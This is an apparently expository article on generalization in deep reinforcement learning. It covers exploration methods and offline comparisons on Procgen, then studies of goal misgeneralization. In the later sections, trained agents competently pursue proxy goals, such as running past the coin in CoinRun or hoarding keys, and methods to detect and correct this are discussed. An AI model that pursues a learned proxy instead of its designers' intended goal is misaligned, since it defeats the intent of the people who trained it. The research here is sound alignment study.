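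EDE then takes the action with the highest value of $Q + c_k\,\hat\sigma_{\text{epi}}$. It collects data with 64 parallel copies of the agent, whose coefficients $c_k$ range from about 0.5 to 18. In the example, a copy with a coefficient of 0.5 moves right, because 7 is greater than 6.5, while one with a coefficient of 18 jumps. Some copies therefore keep exploring even after the agent plays its training levels well, which keeps unusual states in the data and makes the network less likely to forget them. The plain DQN and QR-DQN agents in the same study had cut their random actions to about 11 per cent by a tenth of the way through training.

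### What the extra exploration did

Jiang and colleagues removed parts of EDE to see which ones mattered on new Procgen levels. QR-DQN with only the uncertainty bonus did better than QR-DQN with only the graded strengths of exploration, and EDE, which has both, outperformed both versions. A version that explored wherever total uncertainty was high did much worse, in both training and testing, than one that used only the epistemic part. An agent that seeks out total uncertainty keeps returning to situations whose outcome it can never predict.

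This may also be why two exploration methods that work well on Atari scored below plain DQN on Procgen. One was DQN with a bonus for total uncertainty, and the other was bootstrapped DQN, in which several value estimates take turns controlling the agent. Repeating the same random action for several steps improved QR-DQN only slightly. Trainable noise in the network's weights, which Rainbow also uses, did better than these alternatives but not as well as EDE.

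On Crafter, a survival game with a new world in every episode, EDE scored 11.7 per cent after a million steps, compared with 4.3 for Rainbow and 4.6 for PPO. DreamerV2, which learns a model of the game, scored 10.0, and a specialized agent with about a hundred times as many parameters scored 12.1. Rainbow and PPO scored almost the same, so there was little of the usual gap between value-based and policy-gradient agents for exploration to explain. EDE's improvement over Rainbow can't be credited to exploration alone, because Jiang and colleagues also replaced Rainbow's distributional method with quantile regression, doubled the batch size and removed prioritized replay.

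Jiang and colleagues also suggest that their results could arise because better exploration helps an agent learn its training levels faster, and the higher training return then raises the test return without any special benefit on new levels. Both effects could occur together. On the grid, agents with equally good training returns performed differently in the test, which is evidence for a separate benefit. The Procgen experiments are less clear, because restricting the bonus to epistemic uncertainty raised training and test scores together, as one would expect if exploration mainly improved learning.

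### Levels that exploration can't reach

Exploration is also unusually helpful in the grid, because the agent could have walked to the test start during training. *Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024) calls such a state reachable. An agent that had memorized the right action in every reachable state would pass any test that starts in one, without generalizing in the ordinary sense. States in new Procgen levels are not reachable, because no action in a training level can take the agent to another level's background and layout.

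Jiang and colleagues argue that exploration can help there too, because new levels contain situations that resemble unusual ones in training. In their simplified version of BigFish, the agent can swim straight up to eat a small fish or take a longer route to another one. In a new level, a large fish is at the top and only the longer route is safe. An agent that has tried both routes may recognize the safe one.

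*Explore-Go* gives a further reason, using a cross-shaped grid with the goal at the centre. Each of the four training levels has its own background colour and starts the agent at the end of a different arm. On the best routes, each colour goes with a single action, so the agent can learn to act on the colour alone. If it wanders into another arm, the same colour calls for a different action, and the shortcut stops working. PPO learned the four levels almost perfectly but often failed when the background was new.

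The proposed remedy begins each training episode with a random number of exploratory steps. The agent then plays on from there and trains only on the later part, so the method can also be used with on-policy agents such as PPO. With up to eight random steps, PPO learned more slowly but did significantly better on new backgrounds over 100 runs. Narrow data can evidently limit policy-gradient agents too.

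The same method had mixed results on Procgen, where Weltevrede and colleagues tested it only with PPO. A separate agent sought out unfamiliar screens for up to 200 steps at the start of each episode. Over five runs, they saw no clear difference in 11 of the 16 games. Scores may have risen in BigFish, Plunder and StarPilot and fallen slightly in Chaser and Ninja. They suspect that the exploring agent was too weak to reach many new situations. Its steps also counted towards the total number of steps, which left PPO with less data to learn from.

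Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024) later tried the method with both families. In *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, they report gains on new levels with DQN and with PPO, in tests that included grid worlds, simulated robots and a first-person shooter. They also found a drawback of broad data that is specific to learning values. When they added a small share of random transitions to DQN's replay buffer in a grid of four rooms, its training score barely changed and its test score rose slightly, but its value estimates for the training levels became less accurate. An unusual state adds a new target to fit, and that target may depend on the value of an action the agent has never tried there. Starting episodes with exploration kept the errors low and improved the test score further. This doesn't isolate the effect of the value errors, as Weltevrede and colleagues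 acknowledge, but it suggests that a value-based agent may need more experience around each unusual state than a few stray visits provide.

### The same recordings for every agent

Researchers can remove exploration from the comparison with offline learning, training every agent on the same recorded games without letting them play. Mediratta, You and colleagues (2023), in *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a PPO agent on 200 levels of each Procgen game and recorded a million transitions of its play on those levels. They then trained other agents on the recordings and tested them on new levels.

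Behavioural cloning trains a network to predict which action PPO took on each screen. Three other methods, BCQ, CQL and IQL, learn values by bootstrapping. Each has a safeguard against overrating actions that the recordings don't contain. BCQ considers only actions that are common enough in the data, CQL adds a penalty that holds value estimates down, and IQL estimates the best value from recorded actions alone. All four used the same kind of network, and each ran five times per game. The table shows average returns on the training levels, then on new ones. The last row gives the average across all 16 games, after normalizing the scores with the usual easy-mode constants.

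| Game | Cloning | BCQ | CQL | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BossFight | 7.2, then 5.9 | 7.4, then 6.5 | 8.6, then 8.1 | 8.5, then 7.6 |
| StarPilot | 20.9, then 17.7 | 25.9, then 22.2 | 26.4, then 22.4 | 24.1, then 22.9 |
| FruitBot | 27.4, then 21.2 | 14.7, then 11.5 | 19.4, then 17.0 | 27.5, then 25.2 |
| CoinRun | 9.5, then 8.3 | 8.3, then 7.0 | 8.6, then 7.2 | 8.5, then 7.7 |
| Jumper | 8.2, then 5.7 | 7.1, then 4.1 | 7.7, then 4.3 | 7.8, then 4.1 |
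| Maze | 9.0, then 4.5 | 7.8, then 2.5 | 7.3, then 3.0 | 7.5, then 2.7 |
| Heist | 7.8, then 2.4 | 4.0, then 0.5 | 3.7, then 0.4 | 5.0, then 0.6 |
| Miner | 12.4, then 7.9 | 8.3, then 1.5 | 7.0, then 2.2 | 8.5, then 1.7 |
| All 16, normalized | 0.51, then 0.24 | 0.28, then 0.05 | 0.29, then 0.09 | 0.37, then 0.11 |

Cloning had the highest score on new levels in 12 of the 16 games. Most of its lead was already there in training, where it was ahead of the three value-learning methods by 0.14 to 0.23, compared with 0.13 to 0.19 on new levels. On average, the value-learning methods had more trouble learning from the recordings than transferring what they had learned. Jumper was an exception: CQL and IQL were only about half a point behind cloning in training but about one and a half points behind on new levels. In FruitBot, by contrast, IQL equaled cloning in training and was four points ahead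 on new levels.

The offline value-learning methods did well in BossFight and StarPilot and badly in CoinRun, Maze, Heist and Miner, as EDE did in the online comparisons. All the offline agents had the same data, so differences in exploration can't have produced the offline pattern. This makes it less likely that exploration fully explains the online one.

### Why cloning isn't policy gradient

Cloning is not a policy-gradient method, so the offline results count less directly against exploration as the full explanation. Both methods raise the log-probability of recorded actions, but a policy-gradient agent weights each action by its advantage and has to find the good ones itself. Cloning ignores rewards, gives every action the same weight, and copies the solution that PPO found after 25 million steps. The offline results therefore compare imitating a successful agent with learning values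 from its games, and recordings of competent play contain few examples of what happens when an agent acts differently.

Offline value methods also differ from DQN in having safeguards that make them avoid unfamiliar actions. Mediratta and colleagues think this is why these methods do badly on new levels, since it leads them to make poor choices in unfamiliar states. DQN has no such safeguards, and when it overrates an action, it can try that action and correct its estimate.

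IQL is partly an imitation method. *Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a bachelor's thesis (Tarazona Rodriguez, 2024), describes how IQL trains a separate policy by cloning, with more weight on actions that have a higher estimated advantage. In the thesis's tests in a grid of four rooms, plain cloning beat IQL on every dataset, from expert to entirely random play, even on the training levels. Since IQL doesn't simply take the action with the highest value, greedy choice can't be the whole reason for its low scores. Errors in the value estimates may have given the wrong actions more weight.

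Mediratta and colleagues trained agents on mixed data, half of it from an earlier version of the PPO agent that scored half as much. Weaker recordings should help value learning, because they let an agent compare good actions with bad ones, yet cloning still scored higher on average. But when they trained and tested agents on a single level with mixed data, the value-learning methods matched or beat cloning in most games. Value learning again coped with one level and fell behind on many, as DQN did when it played for itself. Exploration can't be the reason here, because these agents learned only from recordings.

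The range of levels in the data mattered for every method. When Mediratta and colleagues kept the dataset at a million transitions but drew them from more levels, up to 100,000, scores on new levels rose significantly. Ten times as much data from the same 200 levels raised them only slightly.

*Imagined Autocurricula* (Güzel, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) repeated the offline comparison with recordings that also included random play. It used seven games, chosen partly because offline methods had done badly on them before, so the results aren't an independent check of which games suit value learning. On new levels, cloning averaged 3.9 points and the three value-learning methods about 2.1 each. The gap was small in CoinRun, where cloning scored 5.3 and CQL 5.1, and large in Miner, where cloning scored 4.7 and no value-learning method scored more than 0.5.

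The same study comes closest to testing a policy-gradient agent on these recordings. Güzel and colleagues trained a network to generate the next screen and the reward, then had an actor-critic agent practise in this simulated game. The agent averaged 4.0 on new levels, about the same as cloning, and 5.0 when training concentrated on the most instructive starting points. Unlike the other agents, it could try actions that weren't in the recordings and learn from the simulated results. Training a value-based agent in the same simulator would show how much of the actor-critic agent's lead over the value-learning methods came from that practice.

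## Losing a skill and pursuing the wrong goal

An agent that misses the coin on a new level scores zero, whether it falls into a pit or runs past the coin to the end of the level without a mistake. Falling into the pit is capability misgeneralization, in which the agent no longer acts competently in a new setting. Running past the coin is goal misgeneralization, in which the agent competently pursues a proxy goal, something that coincided in training with the intended goal, which the agent was rewarded for achieving.

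Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) formalized this distinction in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* and produced the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in trained agents. Their slides on the work show both failures in CoinRun. Changing the screen's contrast makes the agent lose its skill, while moving the coin leaves the skill intact but sends the agent to the wrong place.

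A competent agent with the wrong goal can do worse than an incompetent one. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order by following an expert bot. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it around the obstacles and collected one penalty after another. Doing nothing or moving at random would usually have scored 0 or 1.

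### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues make "acts towards a goal" precise with a method from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018). The method compares two explanations of a system's behaviour. One treats the system as a device, which follows a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and the other treats it as an agent, which pursues a goal. Newton's laws predict the path of a falling stone better than the idea that the stone wants to reach the ground, so the device explanation fits better. The agent explanation suits a strong Go program, because "it tries to win" is short and predicts a lot, while a rule would have to list a huge number of network weights.

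Let $\tau$ be a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions in an episode. The method calculates how probable the trajectory is under each kind of explanation:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\, \eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\, \eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

Here $R$ ranges over the rewards an agent might be pursuing, $d$ ranges over the possible devices, and each $\eta$ is a prior weight, set before anyone sees the behaviour. Langosco and colleagues define a policy as undergoing goal misgeneralization if it earns low reward in the new setting and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average for its trajectories there. If the reward is low and the device explanation is better, it is a capability failure.

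For example, suppose an agent makes ten moves on a grid of 400 squares, following the only shortest path to one square. The prior probability that this square is its goal is 1 in 400. If all error rates from 0 to 1 are equally likely, the probability that an agent with this goal makes ten correct moves in a row is 1 in 11. Multiplying the two gives about 1 in 4,400. An agent that picked one of four directions at random would make the same ten moves with a probability of about 1 in a million, so the goal is a much better explanation.

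The devices in this test react only to the kind of square in front of them, so "always go right" requires fixing the action in just two or three situations. With four possible actions, such a rule has a prior weight of at least 1 in 64, compared with 1 in 400 for a particular goal. The method therefore tends to explain a winding route by a goal and a straight run to the right by a device.

Langosco and colleagues tested the definition on four kinds of path through a 20-by-20 grid. In the table, a lower number means a better explanation, and the last column is calculated from even starting odds.

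| Path | $-\log p_{\text{agt}}$ | $-\log p_{\text{dev}}$ | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its training position, reached | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, path leads to the old position | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| New starting point, mostly random moves | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goal moved, path leads to the new position | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

Only the capability failure, in the third row, counts as not goal-directed. The path to the old position reflects the wrong goal, but it is as clearly an agent's path as the two successful ones.

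These paths came from scripts, not from trained networks. In the capability failure, the scripted agent moved at random for 50 steps unless it found a memorized route. Guessing 50 moves among four directions gives a value of 69.3, so neither explanation predicts this path better than guessing, and the device explanation fits only slightly better than the other. The table shows that the formula sorts clear cases correctly, but it doesn't show that a trained network has a goal. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments and that a useful prior over goals is hard to define. For Procgen, they instead proposed a plausible proxy goal for each agent and checked whether the agent's behaviour fitted it.

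The definition also doesn't specify how much skill the agent must keep. Shah and colleagues add the condition that the agent must still be capable of the intended goal in the new setting, meaning that it could do well after a little further training. If an agent ran expertly to the end of a level but could not easily learn to turn back for a coin, Langosco and colleagues would call this a goal failure, while Shah and colleagues would call it a capability failure.

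The definition also leaves "low reward" undefined. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) suggest comparing an agent's performance with what would have happened if nobody had deployed it, and treating anything worse as harmful. In CoinRun the score without an agent is zero, so an agent that runs past every coin is useless but not harmful. The agent that followed the wrong bot scored below zero, which counts as harmful.

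### Why an ordinary Procgen test can't reveal a wrong goal

Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralization requires two conditions. First, training must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that still work in the new setting, since otherwise it will simply fail. Second, some proxy must correlate with the reward in training but not in the new setting. These conditions make a wrong goal possible but not certain. They expect agents to prefer a proxy when it is easier to learn than the intended goal, either because it depends on simpler features or because the agent encounters it more often.

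To meet the first condition, they trained their Procgen agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 hard levels, compared with 200 levels in the easy protocol.

An ordinary Procgen test doesn't meet the second condition. In CoinRun, the coin is at the right-hand end of every level, because the same generator makes the training and test levels. An agent heading for the coin and an agent heading for the end wall would both run right and earn the same 10 points. PPO's good score on new CoinRun levels is therefore equally consistent with both goals.

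In the ordinary test, low scores come from a lack of skill, not from pursuing the wall instead of the coin. A skilled agent whose only goal was to reach the wall would still pick up the coin when it got there. So this proxy goal can't be the reason if PPO does worse on new levels than on its training levels, or if the value-based agent EDE misses many coins on both.

A shifted test separates the two goals, for example by putting the coin somewhere else. CoinRun needs no other change, because its normal levels already contain the coincidence. Maze normally puts the cheese in a random place, so Langosco and colleagues had to create a coincidence in the training levels. They did the same with Heist, which they turned into Keys and Chests. All four of their shifted tests used PPO.

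| Test | Training levels | Shifted levels | What the PPO agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin in a random reachable place | Generally ran past the coin to the end |
| Maze with moved cheese | Cheese in the top right corner | Cheese in a random place | Went to the top right corner |
| Maze with two objects | A yellow diagonal line | A yellow gem and a red diagonal line | Went to the gem 89% of the time |
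| Keys and Chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

### Hitting the coin by accident

In the shifted CoinRun test, the coin often lies in the agent's path, so even an agent that ignores it will touch it in many levels. A score therefore means little without a baseline. Three teams each worked out a baseline in a different way.

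Langosco and colleagues counted an episode as a goal failure if the agent reached the end of a shifted level without the coin. They measured capability failures, in which the agent died or got stuck, separately on levels of the training kind. As a baseline for goal failures, they calculated how often an agent would run into an invisible coin. The agent trained with the coin always at the end had fewer goal failures than this baseline predicts, so it may have been slightly drawn to the coin, even though it generally ran past it. They describe its proxy goal as moving right, although its critic gave the highest value to being at the end wall.

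Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with the coin made invisible to their trained agents. The agents earned almost exactly the same reward as when they could see it, averaged over ten training runs, each tested on 1,000 episodes. This is the cleanest of the three baselines because the agents and their skills stay the same and only the coin's visibility changes. The result suggests that the coin attracted the agents little, if at all.

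In their replication, Shah and colleagues trained agents with V-MPO, another on-policy method, instead of PPO, and gave them a memory, which the agents of Langosco and colleagues lacked. Running past the coin is therefore not specific to PPO or to agents without memory. But V-MPO also trains a policy together with a value estimate, so the replication didn't test agents that learn only values.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on *CoinRun* following Langosco and colleagues, with the same numbers of levels and steps. They don't name the algorithm, but it was presumably PPO. The agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of 50,000 shifted levels. That was only 3.63 percentage points more than their baseline, a script that chose at random between moving right, right and up, and right and down, and got the coin in 55.50 per cent of levels.

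The difference of 3.63 points is too large to be luck in the choice of levels, given how many there were. One possible cause is that the trained agent avoids monsters and lava better than the script, so it survives to pass more coins. Another is that it is slightly attracted to coins. Armstrong and colleagues think better survival is a plausible explanation and support it with an example in which the agent jumps up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. Making the coin invisible would have tested this explanation directly, as it did for Shah and colleagues.

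An agent can evidently have the wrong goal and still get the coin in well over half the levels. Its absolute score in a shifted test is therefore about as poor a measure of its goal as its score in an ordinary one. The useful measure is how far its shifted-test score exceeds that of an equally skilled agent that ignores the coin.

Armstrong and colleagues also built an agent that could form new guesses about its goal. It explored 50 shifted levels without reward, compared them with what it had seen in training, and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person could then pick the right candidate by looking at two pictures. After another 100,000 steps of training on the coin candidate, the agent got the coin in 71.70 per cent of shifted levels. An agent that pursued both candidates at once, without the human choice, got it in 65.42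 per cent. The method is proprietary, which makes it hard to assess. But 100,000 steps is only 0.05 per cent of the original training, so the result suggests that the standard agent was close to having the skill to collect more coins, which is roughly what the stricter definition of Shah and colleagues requires.

### How much variety corrects the goal

If a wrong goal comes from a coincidence in the training levels, breaking the coincidence in training should correct it. Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents on CoinRun, each with a larger share of levels in which the coin was in a random place. A share of 2 per cent, or 2,000 out of 100,000 levels, was enough to greatly reduce goal failures in the shifted test, and larger shares reduced them further.

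Shah and colleagues instead placed the coin at random within the last fifth of each training level. The resulting agents found coins anywhere in a level, including parts where they had never seen one in training.

The corner in Maze was a more persistent proxy. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the top right corner and enlarged the region from one training run to the next. As the region grew, the agents did better on fully random mazes, but they kept using the corner as a proxy until the region was quite large. This is probably because the cheese is never far from the corner when the region is small, so an agent that goes to the corner first wastes only a few steps. In CoinRun, by contrast, an agent that runs past the coin to the end wall loses all 10 points.

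Sometimes an agent pursues the wrong goal when only the length of its episodes changes. Shah and colleagues trained V-MPO agents in a small grid world where apples earn a point, monsters cost a point, and shields destroy monsters. Agents trained in episodes of 25 steps, when monsters are almost always around, learned to collect shields. In episodes of 200 steps, they kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters had gone. They partly switched to apples, so their behaviour fell between the intended goal and the proxy, and a definition that treats having the wrong goal as all or nothing fits this case badly. Agents trained in episodes of 100 steps, which included some time without monsters, behaved almost like those trained on 200.

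### A gem, a line and a pile of keys

In the test with two objects, a PPO agent first learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. When it was then placed in a maze with a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89 per cent of the time. This figure comes from 102 episodes and excludes those in which the only way to the gem led through the line. Whether the agent learned a wrong goal depends on what the designer intended, because the object rewarded in training was both yellow and a line, and the reward did not specify whether colour or shape mattered.

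The 89 per cent is also weaker evidence than it looks. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that shrinking the picture to the size the agent receives made the line disappear in about half of the levels, and the gem in only about a fifth. In many episodes, the agent may have gone to the gem simply because it couldn't see anything else.

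Ramanauskas and Şimşek repeated the test with objects that were always visible, in mazes of 5 by 5 squares without dead ends, again with PPO. They measured skill as the average number of steps to reach either object, which was about 4 for a trained agent and 96 for random play. They measured preference as the share of episodes in which the agent reached a given object first. To see how often agents reached an object by accident, they made one object invisible. Agents stepped on it on their way to the other about 20 per cent of the time. An agent that reaches the gem first in 80 per cent of levels may therefore be pursuing only the gem.

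Most of 100 agents still strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line without losing any skill. But when the line was green instead of red, many agents preferred the line. A preference for yellow can't explain this, and neither can a preference for lines, since most of the agents had passed over the red one. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that because a yellow object is bright in both the red and green channels of the image, an agent can learn to find it through either. An agent that relies on the green channel will treat a green line as its goal and miss a red one. Which channel an agent uses is arbitrary and can change with the random seed. When the line was blue, some agents lost their skill as well, so the same kind of test can produce both a loss of skill and pursuit of the wrong goal.

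Keys and Chests differs from the other tests because the proxy, collecting keys, never matched the reward perfectly. The agent earns a point for each chest it opens and nothing for keys, but opening a chest uses up a key. When keys are scarce in training, collecting every key is a good strategy. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, half the keys are useless, but the PPO agent still went out of its way to collect every key before it opened the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys displayed in its inventory at the top of the screen. Since the agent gets no reward for reaching those pictures, this behaviour is good evidence that it was pursuing keys for their own sake. The detours to collect useless keys are weaker evidence, because a badly planned route to the chests could also include them.

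### Looking for the levels that matter

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) examines how rare the corrective levels can be before an agent learns the proxy. The paper calls a level distinguishing if an agent can pursue the proxy perfectly and still fall well short of the best possible return. Every normal CoinRun level is non-distinguishing, because the best way to the wall is also the best way to the coin.

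Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1, that a share $\alpha$ of training levels is distinguishing, and that training ends within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if $\alpha \leq \varepsilon$, a policy that pursues the proxy in every level can meet this training criterion. For example, if 1 per cent of the levels are distinguishing, such a policy loses at most 0.01 on average, even if it scores nothing in those levels. The theorem shows that the criterion allows the wrong goal, but not that an agent will learn it. It makes no assumption about the algorithm, so it applies to value-based agents too.

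Their remedy is to train on the levels where the agent has the most to gain. The regret of a policy $\pi$ in a level $\theta$ is the return it gives away there:

$$G^R(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\theta) - V^R(\pi;\theta)$$

Here $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ is the expected return of the policy in that level. In minimax-regret training, an adversary chooses levels with high regret and the agent learns to reduce it. An agent that always runs to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there, so the adversary picks levels with the cheese elsewhere until the agent learns to look for it. If the adversary chose levels with low returns instead, it would pick unsolvable mazes, from which the agent learns nothing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest possible worst-case regret is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best return on any mix of the available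 levels. The guarantee requires a reward that is correct even in the rare levels.

They tested this in three grid worlds: a version of the moved-cheese Maze, a version of Keys and Chests, and one where the mouse has to find cheese that usually lies on a dish in training. With ordinary training, which draws levels at random from a fixed mix, agents learned the proxy in the first two worlds unless about 10 per cent of the levels were distinguishing. In the dish world, 1 per cent was enough to prevent this. The 2 per cent that was enough in CoinRun therefore doesn't apply to every environment.

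A low return in the distinguishing levels could also have meant that the agents couldn't play well. Abdel Sadek and colleagues ruled this out with two further measurements. First, the agents scored well in non-distinguishing levels, which showed that they could play. Second, the researchers rescored the distinguishing levels as if the proxy were the goal, giving a point for reaching the corner or the dish. These proxy scores were high where the true scores were low. This is more direct evidence than a baseline for accidental hits because it shows what the agents achieved as well as what they missed.

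The check is less exact for Keys and Chests because no single score measures the proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead counted the keys the agents were carrying. The distinguishing levels had at most three chests, so an agent carrying more than three keys had probably collected too many.

Regret-based training usually did better than the random mix. In the moved-cheese world, every version of it corrected the goal when only 1 per cent of the levels were distinguishing. The most powerful version was given the exact best return in each level and could make altered copies of useful levels. It stayed robust in all three worlds at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to 0.001 per cent. A real designer wouldn't know the best return, and when the same method had to estimate it from the agent's own best attempts, it did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests. Agents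 seldom did well by chance in levels with few chests, so the method underestimated how much they were losing there. If training contained no distinguishing levels, regret-based training could help only if its alterations could create some, for example by moving the cheese.

All of these methods updated the policy with PPO, so the differences between them come from the choice of levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues didn't train a value-based agent on the same mixes. Doing so would show whether it needs more or fewer distinguishing levels than PPO to learn the intended goal.

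## What "goal" can mean in each kind of agent

Researchers use shifted tests to infer an agent's goal from where it goes. For many agents, they could also try to infer the goal from the agent's internal ratings of states or actions. These two methods can give different answers because "goal" can refer to at least three things.

The behavioural goal is the reward that best explains what the agent does, which is the sense Langosco and colleagues use in their definition of goal misgeneralization. Another candidate is the set of states to which the agent's value estimate gives the highest values. The last is the implied reward, meaning the reward that would make the agent's action values correct. With correct values, $Q(s,a)$ equals the Q-learning target, $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$. Solving for the reward gives

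$$r_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

This holds for deterministic games, in which action $a$ always leads from $s$ to the same next state $s'$. If the action ends the episode, the last term is zero.

| | Value-based (DQN) | Actor-critic (PPO) | Pure policy gradient (REINFORCE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural goal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Highest-valued states | Yes, from the best action value in each state | Yes, from the critic | No |
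| Implied reward | Yes, for every action | Only an average over the policy's actions in each state | No |

PPO's critic estimates the value of states, not actions, so its estimates don't rank the available actions. Some other actor-critic agents learn action values for their current policy, and for those the formula uses the policy's average next value instead of the maximum. If the policy and the game's dynamics are known, each reward function then corresponds to exactly one set of action values. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) relies on this result, and *SequenceMatch* (2023) includes a proof for values that contain an entropy bonus.

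An agent trained with REINFORCE and no critic learns only action probabilities. One could infer action values by assuming that the probabilities are a softmax of them, but REINFORCE's training doesn't ensure this. Even if the assumption held, the probabilities would show only how much better one action is than another in the same state. *Deep PQR* (2020) recovers the values themselves by using an anchor action, whose reward the researcher has to know in advance.

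### A corridor with a moved coin

Suppose a corridor has five squares, numbered from left to right, with a wall at each end. The agent starts in square 1 and can step left, step right or grab. Grabbing always ends the episode. It earns 10 points if the coin is in the agent's square and nothing otherwise. In training, the coin was always in square 5. The discount factor is 0.9.

A value-based agent has learned the correct values for these levels, but its network ignores where the coin is. When the coin moves to square 3, the values stay the same:

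| Action | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 (coin) | Square 4 | Square 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step left | 5.90 | 5.90 | 6.56 | 7.29 | 8.10 |
| Step right | 6.56 | 7.29 | 8.10 | 9.00 | 9.00 |
| Grab | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10.00 |

In square 3, the greedy agent estimates a value of 8.1 for stepping right and 0 for grabbing, so it walks past the coin. It then grabs in square 5, where there is no coin, and earns no points. Grabbing the coin would have given it a return of 8.1.

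The first four steps each have an implied reward of 0 (6.56 − 0.9 × 7.29, 7.29 − 0.9 × 8.1, 8.1 − 0.9 × 9 and 9 − 0.9 × 10). The implied reward is 10 for grabbing in square 5 and 0 for grabbing the coin in square 3. In this case, the goal is the right-hand end in all three senses.

They need not agree if the values change. One altered network adds 5 to all three values in square 3. Another leaves everything as it was except the value of grabbing in square 3, which rises from 0 to 8. Neither change affects which action is best in any square, so the agent behaves exactly as before. The implied rewards do change:

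| Action | Original network | All values in square 3 raised by 5 | Value of grabbing in square 3 raised to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step right from 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Step right from 2 | 0 | −4.5 | 0 |
| Step right from 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Step right from 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grab in 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Grab the coin in 3 (not taken) | 0 | 5 | 8 |

In the network with all three values raised, the changes in points cancel out whatever route the agent takes. The coin seems to have become worth 5 points, but the agent would also get those 5 points for stepping right out of square 3, and it would lose 4.5 points on entering that square, which is 5 points discounted by one step.

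Raising only the value of grabbing to 8 brings the agent close to stopping for the coin, but doesn't change what it does in this level. It still walks past because walking has a value of 8.1, though it would stop if grabbing had a value of 8.2. We can't tell from its behaviour here whether the coin is worthless to it or almost worth stopping for. We can tell from the gap between the two action values, which is 8.1 in the original network and in the one with all three values raised, but only 0.1 when grabbing alone is raised.

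Langosco and colleagues mention Amin and Singh's distinction, which fits these two cases. Some rewards lead to the same choices in every situation, so no test of behaviour could tell them apart. Others lead to the same choices only in the situations tested so far, so behaviour on a new level might tell them apart.

### Why the implied reward can mislead

Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour, has to deal with the same kind of offset. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) first estimates action values from recorded behaviour. It then determines the unknown offset using states where the episode has ended, since their value must be zero. Finally, it computes the reward as the action value minus the discounted next value.

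*Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints* (2020) derives a closed-form reward for an agent whose action probabilities are a softmax of the optimal values. The paper calls this the true reward. It reproduces the agent's probabilities exactly, but so would any reward that differs from it by an offset like the one added to square 3, and calling one of them the true reward requires a further assumption.

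A DQN agent's network outputs values that include the offsets, so nobody has to guess the offsets, but they can be a by-product of value overfitting. If a familiar background makes every value in a level 2 points too high, then with a discount factor of 0.99 the implied reward rises by 0.02 for each ordinary step and by 2 for the last one. The agent would appear to have a small extra goal, although its actions had not changed.

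A deeper problem is that a greedy agent is always optimal for its implied reward, even if its network is untrained and has random weights. The implied reward is defined so that the agent's action values satisfy the equation for optimal values. For any reward, only one set of action values satisfies that equation, a standard result restated in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (2017), so the agent's values must be the optimal ones.

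The implied reward therefore makes every mistake look like a preference. Suppose a new level of the corridor has a trapdoor that drops the agent back into square 1 whenever it steps right from square 3. An agent with the original values will loop through squares 1 to 3 forever. The implied reward of each fall is 8.1 − 0.9 × 6.56, or about 2.2. If the agent did earn that reward for each fall, once every three steps, its return from square 3 would be 8.1, as the network predicts. By this measure, the agent is falling through the trapdoor on purpose. It is more sensible to call this a capability failure, because the agent's values are wrong and it no longer knows how to reach the end.

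So we can't tell from the implied reward alone whether an agent has the wrong goal or lacks skill. It is a more useful description of what the network has learned once other evidence, such as high scores on ordinary levels, shows that the agent is competent.

### An actor and a critic that disagree

Langosco and colleagues found that a PPO agent's behaviour and value estimates in CoinRun suggested different proxy goals. They averaged the critic's value estimates over 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The value was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. They also mapped which parts of the screen affected the value most, and the maps highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin.

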